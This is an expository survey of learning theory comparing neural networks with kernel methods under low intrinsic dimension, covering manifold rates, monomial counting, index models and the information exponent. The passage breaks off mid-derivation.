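# Low intrinsic dimension of data and the advantage of neural networks over kernel methods

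## Neural networks, kernel methods and three meanings of low-dimensional data

Neural networks and kernel methods both learn from $n$ training examples, each an input with its correct output, to predict the outputs of new inputs. A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input to each training input, using a measure of similarity that does not change during training. Training changes a neural network's internal weights, so it can also change which aspects of an input affect the output. Networks often need fewer examples than kernel methods to reach the same error. One possible explanation is that training tunes a network to the few degrees of freedom that matter for the prediction, while a kernel still depends on the whole input. For example, an image may consist of thousands of pixel values, but perhaps only a few degrees of freedom matter for deciding what it shows.

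An input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the ambient dimension. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, $d = 784$. The intrinsic dimension $m$ is the number of coordinates needed to locate an input within the set where the data lies. The target $f_*$ is the unknown function that assigns each input its correct output. The sample complexity of a method is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error, where error is the average squared difference between prediction and target on new inputs.

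### Two-layer networks and kernel ridge regression

Most of the theory concerns networks with two layers:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle).$$

Each of the $N$ neurons takes the inner product of the input with its own weight vector $w_i$ and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(u)=\max(u,0)$. The network outputs the sum of the results, weighted by $a_i$. The first-layer weights $w_i$ therefore determine which directions in input space the network responds to, and the output weights $a_i$ only combine the responses. Training usually uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples.

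A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that gives the similarity of two inputs. The standard way to learn with one is kernel ridge regression, which looks for a function that fits the training outputs $y_i$ while keeping a penalty on complexity small. The penalty has a strength $\lambda$, and the kernel determines which functions count as complex. As Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, show, the solution has an explicit form:

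$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad c=(K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

Here $K_n$ is the $n \times n$ table of similarities among the training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $y$ is the list of training outputs. Finding $c$ means solving one linear system. Every kernel corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features $\phi(x)$, with $K(x,x')=\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$, and kernel ridge regression is the same as penalized linear regression on those features. The training outputs affect the coefficients $c_i$ but not $K$.

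Random features stand between the two families. In this model the first-layer weights $w_i$ of a two-layer network stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the $a_i$. The network is then a linear regression on the features $\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)$. As the number of neurons grows, ridge regression on these features approaches kernel ridge regression with the kernel

$$K_{\mathrm{RF}}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w,x'\rangle)\big],$$

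an average over the random draw of a single weight vector.

### Lazy training and feature learning

A network that trains all its weights is not in general a kernel method, but it turns into one if the weights barely move. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. Close to $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\theta-\theta_0,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\rangle.$$

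The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though not in $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ serves as the list of features. It depends on the input and on the random start, and training does not alter it. Each step of gradient descent moves $\theta$ by some combination of the gradients at the $n$ training inputs. So what training adds to the starting function is a weighted sum of the terms $\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)\rangle$, one for each training input, and this is a kernel method by definition. For a very wide network the kernel settles to a limit that no longer depends on the random draw, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In the two-layer case it has two parts. The output weights contribute $K_{\mathrm{RF}}$, and the first-layer weights contribute

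$$K_{\mathrm{NT}}(x,x')=\frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}{d}\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle w,x'\rangle)\big],$$

where $\sigma'$ is the derivative of $\sigma$.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this regime lazy training and traced it to the scale of the output more than to the number of weights. If a network starts with output zero and its output is multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$, a change in the weights of order $1/\alpha$ is enough to fit the data, and the gradient hardly changes over so short a distance. Large width has the same effect when the sum over $N$ neurons carries a factor $1/\sqrt{N}$, because tiny changes in very many weights then add up to a full-sized change in the output. With a factor $1/N$, such tiny changes are not enough, and the weights have to move further. Geiger, Petrini and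 Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, describe a smooth crossover between the two regimes at finite width, so a real network can be anywhere between them.

Feature learning is training in which the first-layer weights change enough to alter what the network responds to. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) also requires the change to be useful, and its definition has three conditions. First, the kernel defined by the trained first layer must differ from the initial kernel by an amount that does not vanish as $n$ grows. Second, nearly all of the target must lie along a few leading directions of the new kernel, where "few" means few compared with $n$. Third, the output layer must be able to exploit this. A kernel method whose features suited the target from the start would predict well but would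 not meet the definition, because its kernel does not change.

### Kernels that nearly match networks, and targets they cannot learn

It is not entirely clear how much lazy training reduces accuracy in practice. Chizat and colleagues trained two wide convolutional networks (networks that apply the same local operations across the whole image) both normally and in the lazy regime on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Lazy training lowered test accuracy from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. These drops overstate how much accuracy kernels lose in general. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training data, because the linear problem was badly conditioned. A random-features method that other researchers had designed for images reached 84.2% without adding shifted or flipped copies of the training images.

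*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes an apparent conflict between experiments and theory. In several empirical studies, replacing networks with suitable kernels caused only a limited loss of accuracy, although at least two studies found a larger gap for convolutional networks. In theory, the gap is very large for some targets. For example, a network can learn a target that is itself a single neuron from roughly $d\log d$ examples, while the corresponding kernel method keeps a substantial error at any sample size polynomial in $d$. These theorems assume isotropic data, meaning data with the same variance in every direction, so the two findings can both be right if photographs differ from such data in some relevant way.

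### The curse of dimensionality

Learning in high dimension is hard without strong assumptions about the target. If $n$ points are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional region, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance takes $2^d$ times as many points, a factor of about a thousand for $d=10$ and about $10^{236}$ for $d=784$, so methods that predict from nearby examples have none to use. Geiger and colleagues note that for a target that is merely continuous with bounded slope, the error is not guaranteed to fall faster than roughly $n^{-1/d}$. They contrast this with measured learning curves on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the error of the best networks falls like $n^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.5. This exponent is hundreds of times larger than $1/d$, even for a small image. Photographs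 and their labels must therefore have a great deal of structure.

Smoothness of the target helps, but the target must be very smooth. Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) recall a classical result that learning a target with smoothness $\alpha$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) takes about $\varepsilon^{-2-d/\alpha}$ examples to reach a typical error of size $\varepsilon$. Unless $\alpha$ is comparable to $d$, the $d/\alpha$ term makes this number impractically large.

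### Counting monomials

A sharper statement for kernels on isotropic data follows from a counting argument. Let the inputs be uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, so that every coordinate has variance one. Call a kernel rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to both inputs leaves its value unchanged. On the sphere, such a kernel depends only on the inner product $\langle x,x'\rangle$. The random-features kernel and the neural tangent kernel are rotation-invariant because the random initial weights favour no direction. The same holds for the kernels of fully connected networks of any depth with independent Gaussian initial weights. The argument does not cover convolutional networks, because their kernels depend on how the pixels are arranged.

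Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree $\ell$ with no lower-degree part. There are about $d^\ell/\ell!$ monomials of degree $\ell$ in $d$ variables, so these polynomials form a space of dimension about $D = d^\ell/\ell!$. A kernel method's predictor is a combination of $n$ functions, $K(\cdot,x_1)$ to $K(\cdot,x_n)$, so its degree-$\ell$ part lies in an $n$-dimensional subspace of that space. This subspace depends on the training inputs, and on isotropic data its orientation is unrelated to the target's. So on average, at most a fraction $n/D$ of the target's squared size lies in the subspace. No choice of coefficients can fit the rest, and the kernel therefore needs on the order of $d^\ell$ examples.

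When $d=1{,}000$ and $\ell=2$, there are 1,000 squares and 499,500 products of two different coordinates, or 500,500 monomials in all. (On the sphere the squares add up to a constant, which removes one.) A rotation-invariant kernel can capture on average at most 2% of a purely quadratic target with 10,000 examples, and at most 20% with 100,000. The same limits apply whether the target is $x_1x_2$, which involves only two coordinates, or a quadratic with half a million unrelated coefficients. Somebody who knew which two coordinates mattered would have only three quadratic coefficients to fit. For degree 3, there are about 167 million monomials.

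Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, turned the count into a theorem that holds for each given target, not only on average. If $n \le d^{\ell+1-\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta>0$, then as $d$ grows no predictor built from a rotation-invariant kernel beats the best polynomial of degree $\ell$, even if its coefficients are chosen with full knowledge of the target. Kernel ridge regression attains this limit once $n$ is also above $d^{\ell+\delta}$, so its error falls in steps as $n$ grows, and at each step it fits one more degree of the target. Near a step, around $n=d^\ell/\ell!$, the error can rise before it falls. Misiakiewicz and Montanari illustrate the theorem with $n\le d^{1.99}$, where the kernel fits only the linear part of the target. This example applies to very large $d$. For $d=1{,}000$, $d^{1.99}$ is about 930,000, which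 already exceeds the 500,500 monomials of degree 2, so the plain count is the better guide.

A similar limit applies to the number of neurons when the first layer stays random, even with unlimited data. In simulations with $d$ between 20 and 100, Ghorbani and colleagues found that a random-features network predicted a quadratic target no better than a constant did.

### Three things that "low-dimensional" can mean

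The count assumes that all $d$ directions matter equally, and low-dimensional structure could break this assumption in several ways. People who call data low-dimensional may mean that the inputs lie on a small set, such as a curve or a surface, so that $m$ is much less than $d$, that most of the variance of the inputs lies in a few directions, or that the target depends on only a few directions of the input. Each of these can hold without the other two, as examples with points in the plane ($d=2$) show.

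Suppose the inputs are distributed uniformly on the unit circle. They lie on a one-dimensional set, because the angle alone locates each point, but their variance is the same in every direction. If the target is the angle itself, in $[0, 2\pi)$, no single direction determines it, because projecting the circle onto any line sends pairs of points with different angles to the same place.

An example of the second property is a Gaussian input distribution with independent coordinates, where the first has variance 100 and the second has variance 1. The first direction carries 99% of the variance, but the points still fill the plane, and the target $x_1x_2$ depends on both coordinates. An example of the third property has independent Gaussian coordinates that both have variance 1, with the target $x_1^2$. The inputs fill the plane and have no preferred direction, but only one direction affects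 the output.

The second and third properties can also both hold but involve different directions. If the data come from the same stretched Gaussian but the target is $x_2^2$, most of the variance lies in one direction and the target depends only on another. Projecting the data onto the direction of greatest variance would discard everything that determines the output.

The first two properties depend only on the inputs, so checking them requires no labels. Measurements of low intrinsic dimension in image datasets are therefore evidence for the first property, but they do not determine whether the third holds.

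The properties also differ in how much they help a kernel. Suppose the inputs lie in a flat $m$-dimensional subspace. The inner product of two inputs is the same in the $m$ coordinates within the subspace as in all $d$ coordinates, so a rotation-invariant kernel already works in $m$ dimensions. If the data are isotropic within the subspace, the count drops to about $m^\ell/\ell!$. With $m=10$ there are 55 quadratic monomials instead of 500,500. A kernel gets this reduction without any feature learning. Unequal variances help less, because directions of small variance contribute little to inner products, but the benefit is limited to targets that depend on the directions of large variance. The third property on its own does not help a rotation-invariant kernel, since the theorem for isotropic data covers every target, including those that depend on one direction. A network can improve most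 on a kernel in this case, by turning its first-layer weights towards the directions that affect the target.

Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) propose that photographs have both the second and third properties, and in the same directions. Most of the variation among images lies in their coarse, low-frequency patterns, and the labels depend mainly on those patterns too. If so, kernel methods perform nearly as well as networks on images because the directions that matter for the labels already dominate the inner product.

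## Data on a smooth manifold, where kernel methods adapt too

A rotation-invariant kernel benefits when the inputs lie in a flat subspace, but most low-dimensional data is probably curved. Photographs taken by a camera circling an object differ only in the camera's angle, so their intrinsic dimension is $m=1$. Yet the curve they trace through pixel space can bend into hundreds of directions, and then no low-dimensional subspace contains it. An $m$-dimensional manifold is a set that is nearly flat and $m$-dimensional close to each of its points. The curve of photographs is a manifold with $m=1$, and the surface of a ball is one with $m=2$.

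Suppose the inputs lie exactly on an $m$-dimensional manifold and the target is smooth on it but otherwise arbitrary. Then a method can avoid the curse of dimensionality only through the structure of the inputs.

### The rate on a manifold

A simple way to predict the output at a point $x$ is to average the outputs at its neighbours, the training inputs within a distance $b$ of $x$. The error in this prediction comes from bias and variance. Bias arises because the target takes slightly different values at the neighbours than at $x$. If the target has bounded slope, the difference is at most a multiple of $b$, so the squared bias is of order $b^2$. For a target with $s$ derivatives, fitting a low-degree polynomial to the neighbours instead of averaging them reduces the squared bias to order $b^{2s}$. Variance comes from noise in the outputs and is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours.

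The dimension matters only for the number of neighbours. If the data fills the ambient space, a ball of radius $b$ holds about $nb^d$ training inputs. On a manifold with data spread fairly evenly over it, the ball holds about $nb^m$, because the part of the manifold inside a small ball is nearly a flat $m$-dimensional disc. Wu and Maggioni (2026), in *The Manifold-Index Model*, set out the resulting balance between squared bias and variance:

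$$b^{2s}\approx\frac{1}{nb^m}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b\approx n^{-1/(2s+m)},\qquad \text{squared error}\approx n^{-2s/(2s+m)}.$$

The ambient dimension does not appear in the exponent. Halving the squared error multiplies the required number of examples by $2^{1+m/(2s)}$. For a target with bounded slope ($s=1$) and data that fills all $d=784$ dimensions, this factor is $2^{393}$, or about $10^{118}$. If the data lies on a manifold of dimension $m=14$, the factor is $2^8=256$, which is large but conceivable, and with $s=2$ it drops to about 23. If the data filled all 784 dimensions, the target would need 56 derivatives to bring the factor down to 256.

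No method can improve on this exponent for all targets of bounded slope. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that if the probability of a ball scales like its radius to the power $m$, every method, including neural networks, has a worst-case squared error of at least order $n^{-2/(2+m)}$.

### Nearest neighbours and local regression

Nearest-neighbour regression averages the outputs of the $k$ training inputs closest to $x$. On an $m$-dimensional manifold, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is about $(k/n)^{1/m}$, so the method benefits from low dimension even though it computes distances from all $d$ coordinates and never estimates the manifold.

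The best $k$ depends on $m$, but Kpotufe gives a rule for choosing $k$ that doesn't require $m$. At each query point, the rule takes roughly the largest $k$ for which a noise term proportional to $1/k$ exceeds the squared distance to the $k$-th neighbour. This nearly attains the optimal rate at all query points at once. The rate depends on the dimension near the query, so if a dataset consists of pieces of different dimensions, predictions are more accurate on the lower-dimensional pieces. The theorem also covers sets that are not manifolds, such as vectors with at most $m$ nonzero coordinates.

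Bickel and Li (2007), in *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, had found the same behaviour in local linear regression, which fits a linear function of all $d$ coordinates to the points around $x$ and gives nearer points more weight. Their argument essentially requires only that straight-line distance is roughly proportional to distance along the manifold for nearby points. They simulated 200 inputs with three coordinates, all functions of a single number. Regression on all three coordinates did almost as well as regression on that number alone.

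Statisticians often call such methods kernel regression, because a kernel supplies the weights, but they are not the same as kernel ridge regression.

### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression also adapts to low intrinsic dimension. In *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines*, Hamm and Steinwart (2020) studied it with the Gaussian kernel $K(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/b^2)$, whose bandwidth $b$ sets the distance over which two inputs count as similar. They define the dimension of the data as the number $m$ for which the number of boxes of side $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the data grows like $\varepsilon^{-m}$. This definition applies to smooth manifolds and also to fractals, for which $m$ need not be a whole number. One of their examples is the Lorenz attractor, which arises in a simplified model of atmospheric convection and has a dimension of about 1.98.

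Apart from constants, their bound on the squared error is

$$\lambda b^{-d}+b^{2s}+\frac{b^{-m}}{n}\log^{d+1}n.$$

The first term comes from the ridge penalty and is negligible when $\lambda$ is very small. The last two are the squared bias and the variance from the earlier balance, with an extra logarithm. With $b=n^{-1/(2s+m)}$, the same width as for local averaging, the error falls like $n^{-2s/(2s+m)}$ up to the logarithm.

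In practice $s$ and $m$ are unknown, so Hamm and Steinwart split the data in half, train on one half with several values of $b$ and $\lambda$, and keep the pair with the smallest error on the other half. They prove that this standard procedure reaches the same rate. It involves no feature learning, because the outputs affect the kernel only through its bandwidth, a single number that applies equally in all directions.

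Random features can also benefit from low intrinsic dimension. *Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Gaussian Kernels on Manifolds* (Dutta and Dutta, 2026) studies features that are cosines and sines of random projections of the input. It shows that roughly $m^2\log d/\varepsilon^2$ of them preserve the Gaussian kernel distance between every pair of points on the manifold to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$. This number depends on the ambient dimension only through its logarithm. The theorem is about distances, not prediction error, but it suggests that freezing a random first layer does little harm on such data.

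### Deep ReLU networks reach the same rate

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* that deep ReLU networks can achieve a squared error of order $n^{-2s/(2s+m)}\log^3 n$. They covered the manifold with small patches and projected each patch onto the flat space tangent to it, which gave every point $m$ local coordinates. They then constructed a network in which one part determines which patch contains the input and other parts approximate the target in that patch's coordinates. The network's size grows exponentially with $m$ but only about linearly with $d$.

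This result is for the network with the lowest training error among all those with a limited number of nonzero weights, and gradient descent may not find that network. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, add that one must know $m$ to choose the right set of networks for such constructions. They also cite Liang and colleagues (2025), who showed that the solutions where gradient descent can stably settle in ReLU networks suffer from a curse of dimensionality.

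Banerjee and Sarkar propose training a separate network for each query point, using only its $k$ nearest neighbours. For $s\le 1$ this reaches the intrinsic rate up to logarithms, and their rule for choosing $k$ doesn't require knowing $m$ or $s$. Their theorem still assumes that training finds the exact minimum. The method adapts to $m$ because it uses neighbourhoods, and the number of points near the query depends on $m$ just as it does in ordinary nearest-neighbour regression.

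When the target is smooth but has no other structure, nearest neighbours, kernel ridge regression and ideal deep networks all have the same exponent in their error rates. Low-dimensional support may explain why learning from high-dimensional data is possible, but it does not by itself explain why networks need fewer examples than kernels.

### Two notions of dimension for a fixed kernel

The result for kernel ridge regression relies on a bandwidth that shrinks as $n$ grows, whereas a neural tangent kernel usually stays the same. Takhanov (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning*, analyses fixed kernels and defines two dimensions that depend on both the kernel and the set where the data lies. Both use the distance

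$$\varrho(x,x')=\sqrt{K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')}.$$

The number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the data in the distance $\varrho$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-d_\varrho}$, where $d_\varrho$ is the metric dimension. For the Gaussian kernel, $\varrho$ is proportional to ordinary distance at short range, so $d_\varrho=m$. For the Laplace kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|)$, $\varrho$ is proportional to the square root of ordinary distance at short range. Halving the radius in $\varrho$ therefore quarters the ordinary radius, so $d_\varrho=2m$. The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network is closely related to the Laplace kernel and has the same metric dimension on a sphere.

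The second dimension, $d_K$, describes how well a few functions can approximate the whole kernel. Each input $x$ corresponds to a function $K(x,\cdot)$. Choose $q$ functions whose combinations approximate all the $K(x,\cdot)$ as closely as possible, and call the largest remaining error $w_K(q)$. The dimension is the number $d_K$ for which $w_K(q)$ shrinks like $q^{-1/d_K}$.

The dimension $d_K$ never exceeds $d_\varrho$. If $q$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the data, every $K(x,\cdot)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the kernel function at one of their centres, so $w_K(q)\le\varepsilon$. Combinations of these kernel functions may approximate $K(x,\cdot)$ better, by an amount that depends on the kernel. On an $m$-dimensional sphere, both dimensions equal $2m$ for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU tangent kernel. For a Gaussian kernel of sufficient bandwidth, $w_K(q)$ falls exponentially, so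 $d_K=0$ even though $d_\varrho=m$.

Takhanov also estimated $d_K$ for the Laplace kernel on several fractals, using an algorithm that repeatedly adds the point whose kernel function is furthest from all linear combinations of the kernel functions of the points already chosen. The remaining error at each step gives an upper bound on $w_K(q)$. The slope of a line fitted to these errors on logarithmic axes gives an estimate of $d_K$.

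| Set | Metric dimension $d_\varrho$ | Estimated upper bound on $d_K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cantor set | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Weierstrass function | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| Sierpiński carpet | 3.79 | 3.29 |
| Menger sponge | 5.45 | 4.25 |
| Lorenz attractor | 4.12 | 3.28 |

The estimate is below $d_\varrho$ in every case, although the two dimensions are provably equal for this kernel on regions with positive volume. The gap is tiny for the Cantor set and largest for the Menger sponge. These are slopes fitted over a finite range, so they suggest a real difference but do not prove one.

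### Why a fixed kernel seems to escape the curse

Takhanov's error bound uses $d_K$. The predictor is the function with the lowest training error among those whose norm in the kernel's space is at most one, where the norm is the measure of complexity that the ridge penalty keeps small. Compared with the best function in that set, its excess error is at most about

$$n^{-(2+d_K)/(2+2d_K)}.$$

This rate is close to $1/n$ when $d_K=0$ and slows toward $1/\sqrt n$ as $d_K$ grows, but is never slower than $1/\sqrt n$. For the Menger sponge, replacing $d_\varrho$ by the estimated $d_K$ changes the exponent only from 0.58 to 0.60. For the ReLU tangent kernel on a sphere, the exponent is 0.517 with $m=14$ and 0.5003 with $m=783$. Halving the excess error therefore takes about four times as many examples for both values of $m$, whereas the earlier calculation gave factors of 256 and about $2^{393}$,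 respectively.

The bound is so mild because it leaves out the error of the best function in the set. This error is zero if the target has norm at most one, but that is a strong assumption. On an $m$-dimensional sphere, functions with finite norm for the Laplace kernel have about $(m+1)/2$ derivatives. Putting $s=(m+1)/2$ into the general rate $n^{-2s/(2s+m)}$ gives the exponent $(m+1)/(2m+1)$, which equals Takhanov's exponent for $d_K=2m$. The exponent stays above one half because the assumed smoothness increases with the dimension.

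For a rougher target, the set of allowed functions has to expand as $n$ grows, and the curse of dimensionality can return because the required norm can grow exponentially with dimension. In *High-Order Gaussian Approximation of Besov Functions on Manifolds*, Lei, Shi and Yuan (2026) use the Gaussian kernel to approximate a target with $s$ derivatives to within an error of order $b^s$, with a function whose squared norm is at most of order $b^{-m}$. With $s=1$, halving the approximation error multiplies this bound by $2^m$, which is 16,384 for $m=14$. Some earlier constructions, which extended the target from the manifold to the whole ambient space, gave a bound of order $b^{-d}$ instead.

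In simulations on spheres in two-, three- and four-dimensional space, Takhanov found error rates close to the predicted ones. However, the outputs were pure noise, so the best predictor was the zero function, whose norm is zero. The experiment therefore could not have detected an increase in error due to the target's norm.

### Constants and noise

An exponent that depends only on $m$ does not guarantee a small error at realistic sample sizes. Wu and Maggioni point out that the constants in such bounds may grow exponentially with the ambient dimension. In Hamm and Steinwart's bound, for example, the factor $\log^{d+1}n$ is about $10^{895}$ for a million examples and $d=784$. On a smooth manifold the power of the logarithm drops to $m+1$, but with $m=14$ the factor is still about $10^{17}$. Hamm and Steinwart's penalty would also have to be smaller than $n^{-49}$ for $s=1$, far below the precision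 of ordinary computer arithmetic.

Nearest-neighbour theory has similar problems. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) gives a rate for the largest error over the whole manifold if $k$ is at least $256\,d\log^2(4/\delta)\log n$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $d=784$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million examples, $k$ would have to exceed 53 million. These guarantees are probably loose, so real methods may do much better, but the theorems do not show how well they perform on a dataset of ordinary size.

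Real inputs are also unlikely to lie exactly on a manifold. With noise in the other directions, the count of $nb^m$ points holds only for balls wider than the noise. Below that scale, the data fills all $d$ dimensions. Bickel and Li show that their result still holds if the noise shrinks faster than the bandwidth. In their three-dimensional simulation, noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 per coordinate had little effect on the error.

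In high dimension, small noise in each coordinate adds up. A standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 784 coordinates moves a point by about $0.01\times\sqrt{784}=0.28$. But the best bandwidth shrinks very slowly as the sample size $n$ grows. For $s=1$ and $m=14$ it is $n^{-1/16}$, ignoring constants. This is 0.42 for a million examples and reaches 0.28 only at about 700 million. Noise of this size would eventually spoil the rate, but perhaps not on any dataset that people use.

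Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, study a related case, in which inputs fill the whole space unevenly. They define a dimension by covering all but a small fraction of the probability, so it depends on the sample size $n$. For Gaussian inputs whose variances fall exponentially from one direction to the next, this dimension grows only like $\sqrt{\log n}$, and it governs the error of the deep ReLU network with the lowest training error.

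If the inputs fill a thick tube around the manifold fairly evenly, a faster rate requires further structure in the target. In Wu and Maggioni's Manifold-Index Model, for example, the expected output depends only on the manifold point nearest to the input.

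## Targets that depend on a few directions of isotropic data

Low-dimensional inputs help kernels and networks alike, but the comparison changes when the inputs fill all $d$ dimensions and only the target is low-dimensional. Suppose each input has $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variance one. An index model is a target that depends on the input only through its projection onto one or a few directions. A single-index model has the form

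$$f_*(x)=g(\langle u,x\rangle),$$

where $u$ is a hidden unit vector and $g$ is the link function. A multi-index model has $m$ hidden directions $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and a link function of $m$ variables, and $m$ stays fixed as $d$ grows.

The inputs alone give no information about the hidden directions, because their distribution is the same in every direction. A method has to find them from the outputs, which generally takes at least about $d$ examples, since $u$ has $d$ unknown coordinates. Once a method has found the directions, the remaining problem is $m$-dimensional, and its difficulty does not depend on $d$.

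### A single neuron

The simplest index model is a single neuron, $f_*(x)=\sigma(\langle u,x\rangle)$. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) cite a theorem about learning this target by training another neuron with the same $\sigma$ by gradient descent on the squared error. Under technical conditions on $\sigma$, the trained neuron reaches an error of order $(d\log d)/n$ once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $d\log d$. For $d=1{,}000$, $d\log d$ is about 7,000.

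By the monomial count, a rotation-invariant kernel keeps some error at every sample size polynomial in $d$, unless $\sigma$ is a polynomial. The size of this error depends on $\sigma$. For a ReLU neuron, the linear part accounts for 73% of the target's variance and the quadratic part for another 23%, so a kernel with somewhat more than $d^2$ examples can explain about 97% of the variance. The next nonzero part has degree 4, so further progress takes about $d^4$ examples. The kernel's predictions of a ReLU neuron may therefore be quite good even though its error does not approach zero.

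Steeper neurons are harder to approximate with fixed features. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) consider a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length $d^2$ and a bias, a constant added before the nonlinearity. They show that a random-features model needs either exponentially many features or exponentially large output weights to approximate this neuron with squared error below 1/50. This holds even if the features are deep networks, as long as their weights are random and training does not change them. At the time, guarantees for gradient descent mostly covered neurons without a bias, so the comparison was incomplete. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (2021) later proved that gradient descent finds a near-optimal neuron with a bias.

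These limits apply only to fixed features and kernels. A kernel method that adapts its similarity measure can do better, and *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that the gradients of a kernel predictor can reveal the hidden directions.

### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

The difficulty of a single-index target for gradient descent depends on its link function $g$. Hermite polynomials are the natural way to describe $g$ when the inputs are Gaussian. The first few are

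$$\mathrm{He}_1(z)=z,\quad \mathrm{He}_2(z)=z^2-1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3(z)=z^3-3z,\quad \mathrm{He}_4(z)=z^4-6z^2+3.$$

For a standard Gaussian variable $z$, any two of different degree are uncorrelated. A link function with finite variance has the expansion

$$g(z)=\sum_{k\ge 0}\frac{\mu_k}{k!}\,\mathrm{He}_k(z),\qquad \mu_k=\mathbb{E}[g(z)\,\mathrm{He}_k(z)].$$

The information exponent is the smallest $k\ge1$ with $\mu_k\ne0$. It is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for $z^2$ and 3 for $z^3-3z$. But it is 1 for $z^3$, because $z^3=\mathrm{He}_3(z)+3\,\mathrm{He}_1(z)$ contains a linear part.

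A kernel has to fit every part of the target separately, so the highest degree that matters determines its sample complexity. For gradient descent the lowest degree matters most, because all parts share the same direction $u$ and any of them can reveal it. A target such as $\mathrm{He}_1(z)+\mathrm{He}_{10}(z)$ is therefore extremely hard for a kernel to fit completely, but gradient descent can find $u$ from the linear part.

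### How the first gradient finds the hidden direction

Consider a neuron with small initial weights $w$ and an output close to zero. Averaged over all inputs, a gradient step on the squared error moves $w$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_*(x)\,\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,x\big]\approx \sigma'(0)\,\mathbb{E}[f_*(x)\,x]+\sigma''(0)\,\mathbb{E}[f_*(x)\,xx^{\mathsf T}]\,w.$$

The input $x$ is the sum of its component along $u$ and a remainder that has mean zero and is independent of the output. The remainder cancels from the first average, leaving $\mathbb{E}[f_*(x)\,x]=\mu_1u$. If the information exponent is 1, the step points towards $u$ or directly away from it, depending on signs that the output weight can correct. *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020) makes the same point about an exact gradient step from zero when the target is a single neuron. With $n$ examples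 instead of an exact average, the step also contains random noise with length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the signal exceeds the noise once $n$ is somewhat larger than $d$.

If $\mu_1=0$, the first term vanishes and the second becomes important. The average $\mathbb{E}[f_*(x)\,xx^{\mathsf T}]\,w$ equals $\mu_0w+\mu_2\langle w,u\rangle u$. The part along $w$ only changes the length of the weight vector. The part along $u$ points in the right direction, but it is proportional to the overlap $a=\langle w,u\rangle$, which for a random unit vector $w$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 when $d=1{,}000$.

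The same happens at higher degrees. For unit vectors $w$ and $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{He}_k(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\mathrm{He}_k(\langle u,x\rangle)\big]=k!\,a^k.$$

The first term of the loss that depends on the overlap $a$ is therefore proportional to $a^k$, where $k$ is the information exponent, and its slope is proportional to $a^{k-1}$. When $k=3$ and $d=1{,}000$, the initial pull towards $u$ is about a thousand times weaker than when $k=1$.

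A rough calculation shows how many examples this costs in one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step uses one new example. With step size $\eta$, a step increases the overlap by about $\eta a^{k-1}$ on average. It also adds a random vector of length about $\eta\sqrt d$ to $w$. Rescaling $w$ to unit length then shrinks the overlap by about $\eta^2da$. For $k\ge2$, the pull is stronger than the shrinkage only if $\eta$ is below $a^{k-2}/d$, which is $d^{-k/2}$ at the start. With that step size, the overlap takes about

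$$\frac{a}{\eta a^{k-1}}\approx d^{(k-2)/2}\,d^{k/2}=d^{k-1}$$

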